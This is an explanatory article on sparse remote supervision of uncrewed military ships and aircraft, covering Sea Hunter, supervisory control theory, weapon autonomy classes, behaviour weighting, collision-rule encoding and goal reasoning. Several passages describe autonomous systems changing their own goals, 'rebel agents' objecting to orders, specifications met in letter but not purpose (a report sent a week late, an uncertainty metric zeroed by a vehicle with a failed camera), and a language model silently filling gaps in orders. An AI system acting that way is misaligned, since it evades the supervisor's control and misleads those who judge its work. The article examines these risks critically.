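# Sparse remote supervision of autonomous military vessels and aircraft, and how much human oversight it keeps

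## What is sparse remote supervisory control?

Sparse remote supervisory control is a way of running an uncrewed vehicle in which a distant person sets its goals and limits, then contacts it from time to time. Between contacts, the vehicle's own computers steer it, avoid hazards and carry on with the task. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used the phrase in the 2010s for an experimental uncrewed ship meant to follow submarines across oceans. The same arrangement suits other ships and aircraft, including armed ones, but it does not determine how much control the distant person really has.

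### DARPA's submarine-tracking ship

DARPA's Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) programme aimed to track diesel-electric submarines, which are very quiet when running on batteries. After finding one, a navy has to keep a warship nearby for as long as it wants to know the submarine's location. The unmanned vessel would take over that job, following its target openly over thousands of miles so that the submarine's crew could no longer count on surprise.

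DARPA's *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phases 2 through 4* (2011), a notice to prospective contractors, set three objectives. The contractor was to design a ship on the assumption that nobody would step aboard at any point in its operating cycle, show that a naval vessel could deploy independently "under sparse remote supervisory control", and produce an anti-submarine capability that the Navy could adopt quickly. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned surface vessel able to track quiet enemy submarines* (2010) explains that under such control, a supervisor on shore would supply high-level mission objectives and monitor the ship's performance over an intermittent link reaching beyond the horizon.

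The programme produced Sea Hunter, which later went into service with the Navy. Breaking Defense described the ship at its christening in April 2016 as 130 feet long and nearly 140 tons, with fuel for about 70 days and a price of just over $20 million. Sparse supervision was the normal arrangement, but according to DARPA's *Wanted* (2015), a person could also pilot the ship remotely if the mission or the circumstances required it.

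Scott Littlefield, who managed the programme, contrasted Sea Hunter with the Predator, an aircraft that a distant crew flies continuously. He told reporters that Sea Hunter's supervisor would plan missions and issue general orders, such as naming an area to sweep for submarines, and the ship would work out the rest. In a press call that month, DARPA (2016) said a human would still be in control but would not be "joy-sticking the vessel around". Much of the engineering effort therefore went into making the ship follow the collision regulations (COLREGs), the international rules by which ships avoid one another, since no distant helmsman would be there to apply them. During testing, a person rode along with a full set of controls as a precaution.

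Breaking Defense also reported that DARPA envisioned "constant human supervision" for the ship, whereas Littlefield told Defense News in 2017 that the aim was safe operation without constant communication with a human operator. The statements are compatible if "constant" means that somebody is always responsible for the ship and ready to answer it. (If another vessel hailed Sea Hunter by radio, for instance, a satellite link would pass the call to a person.) That reading is a guess, but the same ambiguity arises whenever an official promises that a human will supervise a machine at all times, because an officer may be on duty constantly but hear from the ship only four times a day.

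### Supervisory control and the supervisor's five tasks

Researchers developed the underlying idea in the 1960s, decades before Sea Hunter, to control remote machines despite a time delay. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the operator's job changes as a computer takes over more of it. They paid particular attention to "human supervisory control of semiautonomous systems".

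A later workshop report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), defines supervisory control in the strict sense as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, adjusting it intermittently and receiving information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors and actuators. Closing a loop means measuring something, comparing it with the wanted value, correcting the difference and measuring again. For example, if a wave pushes a ship's bow from its set heading of 090 degrees to 094, the autopilot turns the rudder until the compass reads 090 again, without human input.

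Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a looser sense, in which a computer turns a person's commands into detailed actions without acting on feedback. The strict sense is the one that matters for Sea Hunter. Under it, they write, the computer can respond to new information with only "blanket authorization" from the supervisor. They took the name from the workplace, where a supervisor gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. How closely the supervisor must be involved depends on how capable the staff are.

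Their supervisor has five tasks, which run in a cycle. Applied to a submarine-tracking ship, they look like this:

1. Plan: decide which waters to search, for how long, and what the ship must avoid.
2. Instruct: turn the plan into orders that the ship's computers can execute.
3. Monitor: check that the ship is doing what the plan requires, and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break into the automatic operation, to end one task and start another or to deal with an emergency.
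5. Learn: use the experience to plan the next mission better.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) still uses the same five stages, with "teach" in place of "instruct", to describe programmers who oversee AI coding agents.

The supervisor's tasks run at different speeds, so a sparse link affects some more than others. In Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle, learning feeds back into planning at long intervals, intervention leads to new instructions at intermediate ones, and monitoring and adjusting alternate at very short ones. A power-plant operator can monitor and adjust that quickly by glancing at a panel, but a supervisor who hears from a ship every few hours cannot. Software on board then has to take over the quick monitoring if it is to happen at all. Planning and instructing lose much less, since most of that work happens before the ship leaves. Sparse supervision therefore moves the human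 contribution towards the beginning of the mission.

From early on, supervisory control was attractive partly because it suited work at a distance. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* recounts that by 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how hard it is for people to steer a remote machine through a time delay. Operators resort to making a small move and waiting to see its effect before making the next. In 1967, Sheridan and Ferrell showed that supervisory control could get around this problem, because the person sends a goal with its constraints and contingencies, and the remote machine makes the small moves itself. An intermittent link makes the same problem worse, with a delay of hours rather than the seconds a spacecraft operator might face.

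### One patrol under three arrangements

Suppose that a navy wants an uncrewed ship to patrol a square of sea, 60 nautical miles on each side, for ten days and to follow any submarine it detects. (The figures here are invented for illustration.)

Under remote piloting, someone steers the whole time, which over ten days takes 30 eight-hour watches. When a fishing fleet drifts into the northern half of the square, the pilot sees it on a screen and steers away. If the sonar picks up a possible submarine, the pilot decides immediately whether to follow it. If the link fails, nobody steers until it returns, unless the ship has a programmed lost-link behaviour, such as stopping or heading home.

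Under sparse remote supervision with a contact interval of six hours, the supervisor and the ship exchange messages forty times. If each exchange takes fifteen minutes, the supervisor spends ten hours on the patrol instead of 240. The ship's software steers around the fishing fleet. The supervisor reads about this at the next contact and may shift the patrol south. The ship also begins to follow the submarine without requesting approval, because its orders allow that. Up to six hours can pass before a person learns of this, unless the ship can call in early.

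If nobody can contact the ship after it leaves harbour, its original plan has to cover everything. The software still avoids the fishing boats and may still find the submarine, but nobody can move the patrol or call off the pursuit, and nobody learns where the submarine went until the ship returns. This would defeat the purpose of a trailing mission, because the commander wants to know where the submarine is now. Operating without contact may suit a survey, where the data isn't needed immediately.

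These are regions on a continuous scale, and a vessel can move between them during a mission. A six-hour contact interval can shrink to minutes when something interesting happens or stretch to days when the link is bad, and Sea Hunter's design allowed a switch to remote piloting mid-mission. A capable vehicle can also be closely supervised. The Alliance for Coastal Technologies (ACT) separated supervision from capability in its 2015 workshop report on surface vehicles, which distinguished "attended", "monitored" and "independent" operation and recommended choosing among them according to the environment, the vehicle's autonomy and the tolerable risk. Remote piloting is attended by definition, but a navy can also assign vigilant watchkeepers to a ship that steers itself well, which is roughly what Sea Hunter's test crew did.

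### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military machines usually describe the person's role in different terms, based on a "loop" in which a system senses something, decides what to do and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no person can approve or stop the action.

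The terms describe a particular function at a particular moment, so they are easily misapplied to a vehicle as a whole. On the imaginary patrol, the supervisor might be in the loop for any change of patrol area and out of it for avoiding fishing boats. Being on the loop takes more than a stop button, because the supervisor has to learn what the machine is about to do and get a message through before it is done. If contact comes every six hours, a supervisor who is nominally on the loop is effectively out of it for anything the ship starts and finishes between two contacts.

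US policy sorts weapons instead of human roles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses three classes:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that a person has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets an operator step in and halt an engagement.

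These classes correspond only approximately to in, out of and on the loop. An operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon, so in US usage a person may still be watching a weapon called "autonomous". A weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if a person selected its target, even if they did so some time earlier and from a long way off. It does not need a person's approval at the moment of impact, so a homing missile can qualify if a person chose its target before launch, even though nobody can call it back. A later section covers the directive's requirements for testing, review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" for these classes.

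### Who steers and who decides to fire

None of the three classes describes how a ship or aircraft moves. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. An unarmed Sea Hunter could cross the Pacific without receiving any instructions, and the directive would not apply to it.

Control of movement and the decision to use force are separate matters, but people often conflate them in public debate about "autonomous warships". Designers can combine the two in any of four ways.

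| | A person selects the target | The machine selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| **A person steers** | A Predator crew flies the aircraft and fires its missile | A crewed warship's close-in gun, in automatic mode, shoots at incoming missiles |
| **The vehicle steers itself** | An uncrewed ship patrols alone for weeks but waits for an order to fire | A loitering munition searches an area and attacks a radar it detects |

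The number of people aboard a ship is a poor guide to who decides on force. The warship in the upper right has dozens or hundreds of people aboard, but in the few seconds that matter, its machine has more latitude over force than the machine on the empty ship below and to the left.

In *UV Sentry* (2012), the naval planners Sarles, Byrd and colleagues sketched a network of uncrewed boats, aircraft and submarines to protect merchant ships from pirates along a 1,000-nautical-mile strip in and beyond the Gulf of Aden. They wanted the network to have sparse supervisory control, among other attributes. But they expected the vehicles to run autonomously only until detecting a threat, and then to become "increasingly less autonomous" as the situation moved towards interdiction.

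In their scenario, a merchant ship typically had about 15 minutes between noticing a pirate group and coming under attack, and the team allowed its system at most 60 minutes to respond. A supervisor who makes contact every six hours cannot take part in a decision that fast. If an uncrewed vessel patrols under sparse supervision and needs a person's order to fire, it needs a good link just when an opponent has most reason to break it.

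The separation also has limits. Even an unarmed 140-ton ship can sink a fishing boat, and following another state's submarine at close range looks hostile whether or not the follower is armed. If a vehicle does carry weapons, its position determines which targets they can reach. An unarmed platform can also be armed later. Littlefield spoke only of sensors for Sea Hunter, but Breaking Defense pointed out that its modular design left open the possibility of arming it.

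### Why build vehicles this way

The case for sparse supervision rests on several practical arguments, and they are not equally strong.

Endurance is probably the most solid reason for sparse supervision. Littlefield wanted a ship that could leave a pier in the United States, reach anywhere in the world and stay out for weeks to months. *ACTUV Phase II*, a project page from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, refers to a 75-day mission, for which the laboratory was to supply software to look after the health of the ship's machinery. Piloting a ship by hand for 75 days would take 1,800 hours, or 225 eight-hour watches, most of them spent looking at empty sea.

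Removing the crew should lower costs, but the published figures are weaker evidence of this than they seem. *Submarine-Tracking USV Under Development* (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2012) attributes the expected savings partly to reduced manpower and partly to a ship design that no longer had to include access, living space and life support. The $20 million price, which looks small beside a warship's, comes from the agency that was promoting the idea and covers only the purchase. It excludes the supervisors ashore, satellite time and the repairs that a crew would otherwise have made at sea.

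Remote piloting usually requires live video, which uses far more bandwidth than occasional status reports. A video stream of two megabits per second adds up to more than 20 gigabytes a day, while a one-kilobyte report every six hours adds up to four kilobytes a day. Sarles and colleagues listed reduced communication needs alongside sparse supervision, and the reduction grows with each vehicle that shares the same satellite.

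Jamming gives a military reason to want vehicles that need little contact. An enemy who jams the link to a remotely piloted vehicle cuts it off from its pilot, while a vehicle that already operates for hours without contact can carry on. A vehicle that rarely transmits is also harder to locate, though this was of little benefit to ACTUV, which was meant to follow its submarine openly. But the supervisor cannot stop the vehicle while the link is jammed, so its resistance to jamming is largely the same property as the loss of human control.

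The last argument is about the number of vehicles per person. DARPA (2018), when it handed the programme to the Office of Naval Research, presented ACTUV as a way to trade a few very capable and expensive ships for many simpler ones. That trade works only if each ship needs a small share of a person's attention. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes engineering and operations, similarly argues that direct control of each aircraft does not scale to large teams, so people have to move from piloting to setting intent and constraints, handling exceptions and authorising actions. The paper cites a DARPA programme that considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. Sheridan and Hennessy had already described one supervisor's computer serving many subordinate control systems, and called this fanning out "a proven principle of organization".

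One supervisor can oversee only a limited number of ships. In the invented patrol, one ship took ten hours of a supervisor's time over ten days. Ten such ships would take a hundred hours, but a person working eight hours a day has only eighty in that time, even if no two ships ever need help at once.

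## How does a vehicle pursue a goal between human contacts?

A ship whose supervisor contacts it every six hours has to turn a short order into continuous rudder and throttle commands. In goal-based tasking, a person gives such an order by stating what the vehicle should achieve and within what limits, and the vehicle determines how to do it. The older alternative is a script. Early uncrewed underwater vehicles followed a fixed list of waypoints and depths, and people looked at the sensor data only after recovering the vehicle, according to *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010).

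*Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh, 2020) distinguishes automatic from autonomous systems in the same way. An automatic system carries out its programmed commands, while an autonomous one chooses among several courses of action using its assessment of the situation and built-in criteria. People write those criteria, often years before the mission, and the supervisor on duty may never have seen them.

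### One order, five layers

Suppose a supervisor sends an uncrewed ship this order: "Search this area until dawn, stay 2 miles from fishing boats, report any submarine." The area is a square 20 nautical miles on each side, and dawn is ten hours away. Designers divide the software in different ways, but the order typically passes through five layers, and somebody has already made a decision at each one.

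| Layer | What it does with the order | Human decision fixed there |
|---|---|---|
| Mission specification | Turns the words into a boundary, an end time, a minimum distance and a reporting rule | What each word means |
| Planner | Lays out a track that covers the square in time | What makes one track better than another |
| Execution monitor | Compares the ship's progress with the plan | How large a deviation matters, and what should follow |
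| Reactive behaviours | Choose a heading and speed, at least once a second | How much each aim counts when aims conflict |
| Actuator control | Moves the rudder and throttle to hold that heading and speed | The limits on rudder angle and engine power |

In *Multi-Objective Optimization in the IvP Helm*, a lecture for an MIT course on marine autonomy, Benjamin (2026) divides the vehicle's decisions into similar levels: where to go next, what path to take, which headings and speeds to command, and which rudder and thrust settings to use. He then asks his students how much of this people can decide before launch. For the search order, people decide a good deal in advance, though not always knowingly.

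Each term in the specification needs a numerical definition. "Dawn" could mean sunrise or the first usable light, which can differ by an hour or more. "Report any submarine" needs a threshold for how strong the evidence must be, since sonar can only indicate that something might be a submarine. In a comparable example from Benjamin's lecture, two vehicles have 9,000 seconds to hunt for mines and receive 100 penalty points for each mine they miss and 35 for each false alarm.

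Those penalties determine how likely an object must be to be a mine before the vehicles should report it. If the probability is *p*, the average penalty is 100*p* for ignoring the object and 35(1 − *p*) for reporting it. Reporting therefore has the lower average penalty when *p* exceeds 35/135, or about 26 per cent. If the instructor had set both penalties at 100, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and the vehicles would ignore objects with probabilities between 26 and 50 per cent that they would otherwise have reported. A supervisor needs to know the penalties to interpret a report of "no mines found".

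The planner then looks for a track. If the sonar covers a strip four miles wide, five parallel lanes cover the square, and the track is 116 nautical miles long, including the short legs between lanes. At 12 knots that takes about nine hours and forty minutes, which leaves twenty minutes to spare, and one long detour around a fishing fleet would use that up.

At that point the execution monitor detects that the ship is late and can no longer carry out the order in full. The ship could skip a corner, speed up and make its sonar less sensitive, or continue past dawn. The order doesn't rank these options. If nobody ranked them beforehand either, the ship follows whatever default a programmer chose.

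### How the ship picks a heading

The fourth layer deals with things the plan left out. A widely used example is MOOS-IvP, open-source software for marine vehicles developed with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. MOOS (Mission Oriented Operating Suite) passes messages between programs. The IvP Helm chooses the vehicle's heading and speed, and also depth for a submersible. IvP stands for interval programming, the mathematical method the helm uses to settle conflicts.

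The helm contains separate modules called behaviours, each of which looks after one aim, such as following a track or avoiding another vessel. On every cycle, each active behaviour scores the possible combinations of heading and speed. The solver then picks the combination *x* with the highest weighted total:

maximise *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₖ*f*ₖ(*x*)

Here *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the score functions of the *k* behaviours, and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are positive weights. Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Method for Protocol-Based Collision Avoidance between Autonomous Marine Surface Craft* that the weights represent how much of one aim the vehicle should give up for another.

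Suppose the ship is heading due east along a search lane and a fishing boat lies ahead. This example uses only three headings and two behaviours to keep the arithmetic short.

| Heading | Progress score | Avoidance score | Total at 1:2 | Total at 3:2 | Total at 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 090° (straight on) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| 110° (slight turn) | 70 | 60 | 190 | 330 | 270 |
| 140° (wide turn) | 20 | 100 | 220 | 260 | 160 |

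When the ratio of the weight on progress to the weight on avoidance is 1:2, the ship makes the wide turn. At 3:2 it makes the slight turn, and at 3:1 it carries straight on. The fishing boat, the sensors and the software are identical in all three cases, so the choice depends only on the ratio. The ship makes the wide turn when progress has less than 0.8 times the weight of avoidance, makes the slight turn between 0.8 and 2 times, and holds its course above 2 times. So a person who set the weights before departure decided what the ship would do here, probably without having this boat in mind.

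According to Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues, a behaviour's weight can stay constant throughout a mission, or the behaviour can compute it from the situation. For example, the weight on avoidance might rise as the boat nears an obstacle. When the weight is computed, humans choose a formula instead of a single number, and a formula is harder for a supervisor to picture.

The scores matter as much as the weights. A score of 0 for heading straight at a boat discourages a collision but doesn't rule it out. A designer who wants the 2-mile limit to be absolute can delete every heading that breaks it, or give those headings a score of minus 1,000. But an absolute limit may leave the ship with no permitted headings, for example when boats approach from three sides, and then it needs another rule for which limit to break. A weighted limit always produces a heading, but that heading may take the ship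 within 1.8 miles of a boat because the search is running late.

A simpler way to combine behaviours is to let the most urgent one take over completely, but this wastes effort because the search has no effect on the ship's course whenever the ship is avoiding something. Another is to average the preferred headings. If one behaviour favours passing 30 degrees to the left of an obstacle and another favours 30 degrees to the right, the average heads straight into it. Summing whole score functions avoids this because the middle heading scores badly on both.

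The method is also fast. In 2006 Benjamin and colleagues ran the solver four times a second on a 600-megahertz computer. The solver guaranteed the best available total for the functions and weights it received, but that guarantee does not help if somebody scored the wrong thing.

In a March lecture, Benjamin (2026) breaks each cycle into five steps: read the incoming data, determine the vehicle's mode and which behaviours should run, collect their scores, solve, and publish the decision. The 2010 paper gives a typical rate of one to four cycles a second, or 21,600 to 86,400 decisions over a six-hour contact interval. It also describes a "backseat driver" arrangement, in which the autonomy software runs on one computer and sends headings and speeds to a second computer that controls the rudder and engine. This lets a navy install the same decision software on many kinds of vessel, so a badly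 chosen weight can appear on all of them.

### Encoding the collision regulations

A ship can't avoid others simply by keeping as far away as possible, because their crews expect it to follow the collision regulations. For an encounter between two power-driven vessels in sight of each other, software generally works in three steps once it has found a risk of collision:

1. Classify the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking, from the two ships' positions and courses.
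2. Assign the duties. An overtaking ship keeps clear. In a head-on encounter both ships turn to starboard (right). In a crossing, the ship with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other normally "stands on", meaning that it holds its course and speed.
3. Constrain the manoeuvre. If the ship must give way, the software lowers the score of headings that would take it across the other ship's bow, and favours a turn large enough for the other crew to notice.

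In the helm that Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues tested, each navigation rule is a behaviour with its own function for scoring manoeuvres. The manoeuvre that the rule prescribes scores highest, and nearby manoeuvres score lower but remain available where the rule leaves some freedom. Because each rule is one of several behaviours, the ship can obey it and still choose the lawful turn that least disrupts its search.

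The classification step is sensitive to small sensor errors near its boundaries. Under the regulations, a ship is overtaking if it comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other ship's beam, or 112.5 degrees from its bow. Suppose a freighter closes on the search ship from its starboard side. At 113 degrees the freighter is overtaking and must keep clear, but at 112 degrees it is crossing and the search ship must give way, so a one-degree error reverses the duties. The rule for a ship in doubt is that it should assume it is overtaking, but the search ship's computer has no direct way to know what the freighter's officer has assumed.

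Other rules are hard to code because they were written for sailors. They require action in "ample time" and "good seamanship", and a ship that is standing on has to judge when the other ship is failing to give way. Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues observe that people are fairly good at handling conflicting rules and using their flexible wording. Near a busy port, several rules may apply at once to several ships, and a turn that satisfies one rule may create a new encounter with another ship. Some researchers have therefore written the regulations as a ranked tree of logical rules, so that the software can record which rule prevailed and why. This log helps investigators afterwards, but someone still has to rank the rules.

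Then there is the matter of what the ship can see. The helm in the 2006 tests received the other craft's position, heading and speed by wireless link. A real fishing boat may transmit nothing, and its legal status depends on what it is doing: a trawler with its nets out has priority over an ordinary power-driven ship, while the same trawler heading home does not. (The separate legal duty to keep a look-out comes up in the section on military vessels.)

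The supervisor's order made no such distinction, so it can conflict with the regulations. If a homebound trawler crosses from the search ship's port side, the regulations require the search ship to hold its course and let the trawler give way, but the order requires it to stay 2 miles away, which means turning. The regulations should take precedence here, but only if somebody set their weight high enough.

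To test whether the encoding works, Woerner and co-authors score recorded tracks separately for safety and for compliance with the rules, drawing on case law and past collisions as well as the text of the rules. Separate scores are sensible because a ship can break a rule while staying well clear of others, or follow every rule and still pass dangerously close. The evaluation can also be tuned to local requirements, so the test itself includes human choices about what counts as good behaviour.

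### CARACaS, a second architecture

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed a different arrangement, CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing). JPL's *Autonomy and Perception for Uncrewed Sea Surface Vehicles* treats robotic boats as a useful stand-in for planetary rovers, since both work with "only sparse supervisory control input from distant human operators". The laboratory also supported motion and mission planning for DARPA's submarine-tracking ship, according to JPL's project page. Under earlier funding from the Office of Naval Research, CARACaS became the basis for autonomy in several uncrewed maritime systems, according to JPL's *Autonomy and Situational Awareness for UMS*.

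Tech Briefs describes CARACaS as three coupled engines, for planning, behaviour and perception. The planning and perception engines share a memory, the world model, which holds the vehicle's current picture of its surroundings. In the invented search, the perception engine would add a fishing boat to the world model, the planning engine would rearrange the search lanes around it, and the behaviour engine would handle the close encounters.

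Early proponents of behaviour-based control saw it as an advantage that a robot didn't need a single, complex model of the world. A shared model is useful on long missions because the planner can use what the sensors found an hour ago, but it also spreads mistakes. If the perception engine labels a surfaced submarine as a fishing boat, the planner will route the ship 2 miles around a submarine that the ship should report.

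In a harbour-patrol demonstration with full-sized boats, CARACaS had four main behaviours: patrol, track, inspect and trail. The boats had to find every vessel entering the area, keep track of it, and inspect it to infer its intent. Inferring intent goes well beyond steering, so an officer who orders a patrol has in effect also accepted the software's criteria for what looks suspicious.

### Changing the plan and changing the goal

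So far, the search ship has had one goal, and the software has changed only how the ship pursues it. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory have gone further with what they call goal reasoning, which also lets the vehicle change its goal. Auslander, Karneeb and colleagues define it as concerning actors that "assume the responsibility" for selecting their goals. Here, "responsibility" describes a software function and does not establish who is accountable for the result.

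The laboratory's basic model is goal-driven autonomy, which *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* demonstrated in 2010 with a program called ARTUE. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, sets out how it works:

1. Expectation: along with each plan, the planner produces a prediction of what the vehicle should observe after every action.
2. Discrepancy: the software compares the prediction with what the sensors report.
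3. Explanation: if they differ, it looks for a cause that would account for the difference.
4. New goal: given that cause, it generates a goal that responds to it.
5. Goal selection: it ranks the new goal against those already waiting, and passes the winner to the planner.

Aha's group ran the model on a small underwater vehicle, with MOOS-IvP beneath it to steer. The vehicle had to survey an area and come back. During the survey, it encountered a simulated surface vessel that emitted engine noise and, in some runs, active sonar pings. When there was only engine noise, the software registered a discrepancy and attributed it to a nearby vessel, but generated no new goal. When there were pings, it attributed them to a hostile vessel nearby and generated a goal of retreating to a safe point. The vehicle resumed its survey when the pings stopped.

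The system responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the water at Chesapeake Bay. This shows that the whole chain can run on the modest computer of a small vehicle. The results are weak evidence of good judgement, because the researchers had decided in advance that pings mean hostility and that the right response is retreat. The other vessel was simulated even in the water trials. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), reporting the same line of work, call it preliminary.

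A planner takes the present state *s* and a fixed goal *g* and searches for a series of actions that leads from *s* to *g*. If the actions fail, it makes a new plan for the same goal. Goal reasoning adds a function β(*s*, *g*) = *g*′, which takes the state and the current goal and returns either the same goal or a new one.

If the search ship takes its lanes in a new sequence to get around a fishing fleet, it has changed its plan. The supervisor can still judge the night's work against the original instructions by checking how much of the square the ship searched. If the ship detects a submarine on sonar and abandons the search to follow it, it has changed its goal. The supervisor had only asked for a report, and a pursuit could have diplomatic consequences. A change of goal leaves more judgement to the machine than a change of plan does, because it replaces the standard by which a person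 would have assessed the plan.

Whether a vehicle has changed its goal or only its plan depends on how the goal is worded. Skipping a corner for lack of time changes the goal if the goal is "search the square", but changes only the plan if it is "search as much of the square as possible before dawn". A navy could therefore truthfully claim that its ships never change their goals, while giving them great latitude by writing the goals broadly.

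Aha describes the Tactical Battle Manager, a program that controls uncrewed wingmen alongside a human pilot in simulated air combat at ranges beyond 100 kilometres. It changes its goal when the pilot commands it to, but also when it predicts that its current goal will fail or when a better target appears. In 200 simulated four-against-four fights against a program that former fighter pilots helped design, it won 165 and lost 5. Opportunities to switch to a better target were the second most common trigger for new goals, after failed predictions. This flexibility probably helped it win, but it also means that the program may attack an aircraft the pilot never chose. A weapon that does this does not fit the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system.

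Goal reasoning is meant for environments where the operator is often out of reach and designers cannot list the right goal for every situation. If they could, Aha points out, the vehicle could simply look it up. ARTUE chose its goals using rules that experts had written. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes a version that learned these rules by asking an expert which goal to pursue and by accepting criticism after each run.

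In a Navy training simulator, the learning version reached 90 per cent of the expert-written rules' performance after 5 trials in a submarine hunt and after 15 in a scenario with storms and icebergs. It asked an average of about 27 questions in the first scenario and 11 in the second. The "expert" was a program that always answered immediately and never made mistakes. When Powell and colleagues removed the criticism, performance could fail catastrophically, because the learning version sometimes made a wrong assumption early on and never discovered the error through its own questions. A vehicle that sees its supervisor four times a day would struggle to learn this way at sea, so it has to be taught before it leaves.

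Aha writes that most goal-reasoning agents stick to a person's commands until they are in a fully autonomous mode, for instance because the operator is unavailable. They may then consider other objectives within the operator's intent. If the link to such a vehicle breaks, the vehicle has more latitude while the operator can no longer correct it. Lost-link behaviour, covered in the next section, partly serves to limit that latitude.

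### Writing an order that a machine can follow

Armies have long had to direct people they can't reach, and they usually do it through mission command. A commander states an intent and acceptable risks, and subordinates work out the rest. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to the Prussian army and summarise its style of order as "what not how". They quote Australian doctrine, which defines the commander's intent as a clear, concise expression of an operation's purpose, method and end state. A later section covers their proposal to treat this kind of command as an ethical standard. The question in this section is how much of a commander's intent software can use.

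The end state and the limits translate fairly well. The Naval Research Laboratory's underwater vehicle used a variant of PDDL, a planning language in which designers list the facts that describe a situation and the actions that change them. Another option is temporal logic, which expresses requirements over time. In that form the search order might read:

- always: distance to every fishing boat is at least 2 nautical miles
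- search the square, until dawn
- always: if the ship detects a submarine, it eventually sends a report

For teams of vehicles, Aha's group used a tool that turns a specification like this into a controller guaranteed to satisfy it. The guarantee is valuable, but a controller can satisfy the specification without serving its purpose. In ordinary temporal logic, "eventually" means after any finite delay, so a ship that detects a submarine at midnight and reports it a week later in harbour has fully met the third requirement. A human officer would never read the order that way, because the officer knows why the admiral wants to find submarines.

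Purpose is the hardest part of an intent to translate for a machine. Hepworth and colleagues mark several principles of mission command "Yes and No" for machines, depending on the machine's capabilities and role. A subordinate who knows that a convoy will cross the square at noon can infer that the report is urgent, that the convoy's route deserves the closest search, and that dawn was only an estimate. Software can act on these points only if someone has turned each of them into a goal, a limit or a weight, or has given it another way to infer them.

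The limit on fishing boats could cause a failure that is harder to notice. A circle with a radius of 2 miles covers about 12.6 square miles. If twelve boats are spread across the 400-square-mile area and their circles don't overlap, they close off about 151 square miles, or 38 per cent of the area. The ship searches the rest, reports no submarines and breaks no instruction, but a submarine captain who knew about the limit would wait beneath the fishing fleet.

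The measure of success can have a similar problem. In one of Aha's disaster-relief simulations, the software measured the remaining uncertainty in a survey by the length of the search pattern left to travel. Aha acknowledges that the area covered by the sensors would be a more accurate measure. With the simpler one, a vehicle whose camera had failed could drive the whole pattern and reduce its recorded uncertainty to zero.

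Powell and colleagues give an example in which a ship follows a clear order but neglects a moral obligation. The ship has learned to resume its cargo run after a storm. This time another vessel nearby is asking for help, but the software treats the difference as insignificant and the ship carries on to its destination. The expert can correct the software afterwards, but too late to help the vessel in distress.

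Large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, could partly solve the problem of purpose because they encode much about what people usually mean. Since about 2023, researchers have used them to translate plain instructions into planning languages and temporal logic. A model could prompt the supervisor to clarify whether "dawn" means first light, or flag that "eventually" sets no deadline. But it can also supply a missing detail without indicating that it did so, and the resulting specification will look just as precise as one the supervisor had thought through.

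If the model drafts the specification before departure, a person can read the draft, and ordinary planning software can test it in simulation. If the model is used on the ship to reinterpret the order between contacts, it becomes another form of goal reasoning, with criteria that are harder to inspect than a table of weights. The cautious arrangement is to use the model for drafting and have separate software enforce limits on its output.

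A good human subordinate also objects to bad orders. Aha argues for "rebel agents" that can do the same, for example when the vehicle has information that the operator lacks and predicts that the plan will fail. He also warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained", and calls for guarantees that any goal changes will match the commander's intent. Objections are most useful when a supervisor is available to respond. Before departure, the search ship's software could show the supervisor its planned track and the waters closed off by the 2-mile limit, and the supervisor could relax the limit. If the fishing fleet arrives at midnight, the same warning may have to wait until the next contact.

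## What can a person still decide over a thin, slow or broken link?

How long a ship's warning takes to reach its supervisor depends on the link and on the rules for using it. *Apparatuses, Methods, and Systems for Supervising Remotely Operated Vehicles Over Sparse Datalinks* (2024), a patent application, defines a "sparse datalink" as one with too little bandwidth or too much delay for the mission. The same link can therefore be adequate for one decision and sparse for another. A satellite message every two hours is enough to move a patrol area but not to steer a ship into harbour.

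### Radio, satellite and sound

Line-of-sight radio can carry megabits per second with almost no delay, but the curve of the Earth limits its range. Two antennas 10 metres above the sea lose contact at about 14 nautical miles. An aircraft at 50,000 feet can reach a ship's mast from about 280 nautical miles away. An enemy can jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies from anywhere in view of the receiving antenna, though a narrow beam makes this harder.

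Satellites can relay signals beyond the horizon. A geostationary satellite sits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down. Satellites in low orbit, such as SpaceX's Starlink satellites, are only a few hundred kilometres up, and the total delay is usually a few hundredths of a second. Neither delay matters much to a ship, which moves about 3 metres in a quarter of a second at 25 knots.

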